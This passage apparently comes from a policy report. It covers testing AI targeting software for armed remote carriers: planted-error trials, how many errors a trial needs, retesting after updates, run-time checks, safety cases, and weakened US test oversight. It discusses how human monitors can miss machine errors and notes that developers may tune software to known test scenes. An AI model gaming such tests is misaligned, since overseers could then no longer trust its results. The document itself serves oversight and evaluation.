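Testers can plant errors in simulated missions so that they know which targets are wrong. Pilots fly the missions with their usual workload while the software proposes targets. In some cases a fuel lorry is labelled "radar", and in others a real radar truck has a bus beside it. The main measure is how often pilots approve a wrong target.

The display has to show something that distinguishes the lorry from a radar. Otherwise pilots can catch the error only by luck, and the remedy is better sensors or a better display rather than more training. Testers also have to count how often pilots refuse correct proposals, because a pilot who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

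A better version of the trial shows each pilot the same scene twice, some days apart, once with the bus and once without. A pilot who approves the attack when the road is empty and refuses it when the bus is there is probably responding to the bus. This is about as close as a trial can get to testing the tracking condition, which requires the decision to change when the relevant facts change.

Testers could run the trial in real fighters carrying no live weapons, as well as in a simulator, by putting false radars on the pilots' displays. The U.S. Air Force similarly used a digital target for its July missile test.

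### How many errors to plant

Suppose an air force wants to show that its pilots approve fewer than 1 per cent of wrong targets. If they actually approved exactly 1 per cent, they would catch each planted error with a probability of 0.99, and *n* independent errors in a row with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a perfect result must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of happening when the pilots are that bad:

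0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The testers therefore need 299 independent planted errors, and the pilots have to catch all of them. A trial that allows for one wrong approval needs 473. If pilots caught all the errors in a trial of 20, the result would support only the claim that fewer than 14 per cent slip through. Small trials are still worth running because they can expose a serious problem. Pilots who were wrong a quarter of the time, as the trained group in France was, would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of catching all 20.

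The hardest requirement to meet is that the answers be independent. Ten pilots with 30 planted errors each produce 300 answers, which would be enough if answers from the same pilot were independent of each other, but they are not. Suppose that 5 per cent of an air force's pilots approve everything when they are busy, and the rest catch every error. Pilots would then approve wrong targets five times as often as the limit allows. A random sample of ten pilots has a 60 per cent chance of including none of the careless ones, and the trial's result would then be a perfect 300 out of 300.

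If the testers instead gave 60 pilots five errors each, they would still have 300 answers, but the chance of missing all the careless pilots would fall to just under 5 per cent. Strictly, the calculation requires 299 different pilots with one error each, more than most air forces could spare. The errors also have to differ, because thirty pictures of the same lorry on gravel are closer to one test than to thirty. Pilots who have found two errors will start looking for a third.

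Planting errors as rarely as they occur in service would reduce this suspicion but take a long time. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, 299 errors require 29,900 proposals, and at 18 seconds each the pilots would spend about 150 hours on decisions alone. Most trials will therefore plant errors more often than they occur in service, and an air force should treat the results as optimistic.

### Software that learns and keeps changing

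Learned software has too many possible inputs to test them all. Twenty types of vehicle, twelve backgrounds, ten kinds of weather, eight levels of light, 36 viewing angles and ten distances make 6.9 million combinations. Testing one a second would take 80 days, and the list doesn't include a tarpaulin or a truck half hidden by a barn. The software may also be right about two similar pictures and wrong about one in between. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components, and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

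Software updates make old test results less useful. A network retrained to recognise a new radar may become worse at recognising buses. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page on the American architecture for this software, promises new behaviours "across the entire unmanned fleet simultaneously", so a new mistake would reach the whole fleet just as quickly.

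The pilots' knowledge becomes outdated too. In his War on the Rocks essay, Search writes that under current guidance, correcting a carrier that cuts a corner of its patrol area would require a change at Air Force level or an amendment to the aircraft's manual, or it wouldn't happen at all. The shared manual he proposes would let crews diagnose such behaviour in common terms and pass updates across the fleet. That would be an improvement, but issuing a new page doesn't prove that pilots have changed what they look for.

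National variants multiply the testing required. Three sets of national permissions, two airframes and three suppliers of mission autonomy give 18 combinations, which would need 5,382 planted errors at 299 each. If the permissions are separate from the neural networks, testers need to repeat the trials with pilots only where a rule changes what the pilot has to decide.

### Bounding, retesting and safety cases

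One answer, which engineers call run-time assurance, is to put a small, conventional program between the learned software and the weapon, like the separate check on the carrier's limits. Testers can run all 16 combinations of the consent check after every update, however complicated the learned software has become. The method suits weapons particularly well because blocking a missile is usually an acceptable response, whereas a program that overrides the steering has to find a safe path. But the small program relies on the learned software's label for the target, so it cannot detect when that software has mistaken a lorry for a radar.

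Retesting after each update addresses some of the remaining problems. Testers can rerun a library of recorded scenes that includes every mistake they have found so far. Developers will tend to tune the software to scenes they know, so the testers should keep some scenes secret and replace them regularly. When an update changes what the software proposes or displays, some pilots should also repeat the planted-error trial.

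A safety case combines the evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. For the armed carrier, the argument might be that 5 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong and pilots approve a quarter of those, so 1.25 per cent of all proposals lead to an attack on the wrong target. Setting out the argument shows which numbers are no longer valid after an update.

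It also exposes a weak step, because the quarter may not have come from errors like the ones the software makes. A truck under a tarpaulin, for example, may fool both the software and the pilot. If all the software's mistakes are of that kind and pilots approve three quarters of them, the result is 3.75 per cent, three times the claim.

Safety cases can also become a formality that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case that failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case for a remote carrier needs a reviewer who is rewarded for finding flaws in it.

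### How the U.S. Air Force tests its autonomy software

The shared architecture, A-GRA, standardises how mission autonomy exchanges data with the aircraft and separates it from the safety-critical flight software, so companies can update one without changing the other. According to Open Arsenal, software can move between aircraft in hours instead of months, and programs from Collins and Shield AI have each flown on both aircraft makers' prototypes. One YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a flight. The U.S. Air Force requires all six suppliers to keep complying with the architecture. Its *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) reports that the 412th Test Wing at Edwards runs the test programmes that validate the approach.

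The separation makes testing easier because, when a tactic changes, engineers don't have to prove again that the aircraft can fly. Switching programs in flight also lets testers compare two of them on the same aircraft in the same weather. But compliance shows only that the parts work together. Two programs may accept the same order to patrol an area and carry it out differently, so a pilot who has learned how one behaves may misjudge the other a minute after the switch. Results from a planted-error trial with one program are therefore weak evidence about pilots using another.

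Competition between suppliers adds a kind of validation, because what the U.S. Air Force pays for the software depends partly on feedback from operators. This gives companies a good reason to listen to pilots, but pilots may also like software that makes approval effortless. If the fee depended partly on how many planted errors pilots caught, suppliers would also have a reason to make refusal easy.

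### What the rules ask of testers

Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software and "realistic" operational testing, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). If the services change a weapon after its first operational test, they must test it again as far as necessary to ensure that its critical safety features still work. This requirement covers an update that breaks a consent check, but it less clearly covers one that leaves the check intact and makes a wrong proposal look more convincing.

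*DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) gives more detailed procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For earlier testing during development, the Pentagon followed its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) with a second guidebook on autonomous systems, completed in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025). The second guidebook recommends practices but does not impose rules. The department intended it to encourage repeated evaluation as a system's capabilities grow, which suits software that changes every few weeks better than one large test at the end. All of this may change soon because DOT&E plans to overhaul the Pentagon's test policies and manuals.

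In Europe, the most developed guidance comes from civil aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no general authority over military aircraft, so a company building a remote carrier doesn't have to follow this guidance unless a customer demands it. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the software will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the software on data they did not use for training. The paper also covers how people work with the software. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

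These demands would help with the problem of radar trucks pictured only on gravel, because the developer would have to explain why there were no pictures of village streets. However, the concept paper leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition, and some of the air-combat software tested at Eglin was trained that way. Civil guidance also does not cover consent to an attack. A defence ministry could adopt the data rules but would have to write the rest itself.

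### Who else sees the results

The Air Force's own testers are the first outside the manufacturers to see the results. According to Airforce Technology, the 412th Test Wing and the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron took part in the October flight with the F-22. These units have the expertise and access, but they belong to the service that wants the aircraft.

DOT&E is outside the services and reports to Congress, which created it in 1983. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. The number later rose to 45, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that posts in air warfare fell from 14 to 4 and had risen only to 6 by January 2026. It also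 reports that the number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

Some programmes left the list for harmless reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But the remaining staff told GAO they had to cover more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) lists electronic warfare among the gaps. Testers need that expertise to judge jammers and lost links. Defense News points out that GAO found a risk, not a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a hidden fault.

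Hegseth has defended the wider reform of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the main danger is that a useful aircraft arrives too late, but less sense for wrong approvals, because if the trial that would find them is skipped, they happen in operations instead.

DOT&E also wants to combine the tests of contractors, developers and operators to save time. GAO has recommended something similar for years, and found that Pentagon test policies did not fully reflect practices such as involving testers early and collecting users' feedback repeatedly. The exercise at Creech suggests that the remote carriers do fairly well on both. The drawback of combining tests is that an independent tester who relies on a manufacturer's data also relies on the manufacturer's choice of scenes. For planted errors, the tester should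 choose the scenes and not tell the manufacturer in advance.

Very little information about such tests is public. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) separately assesses twelve Air Force programmes, including new sensors for the F-22, but none of the remote carriers that the F-22 will direct. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to justify the cuts to DOT&E and his decision to classify weapons reports that used to be public, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew which decoys fool pilots would build more of them. But an air force could publish how many pilots took part in a trial, how many errors the testers planted and how many of those errors the pilots approved, without describing the decoys.
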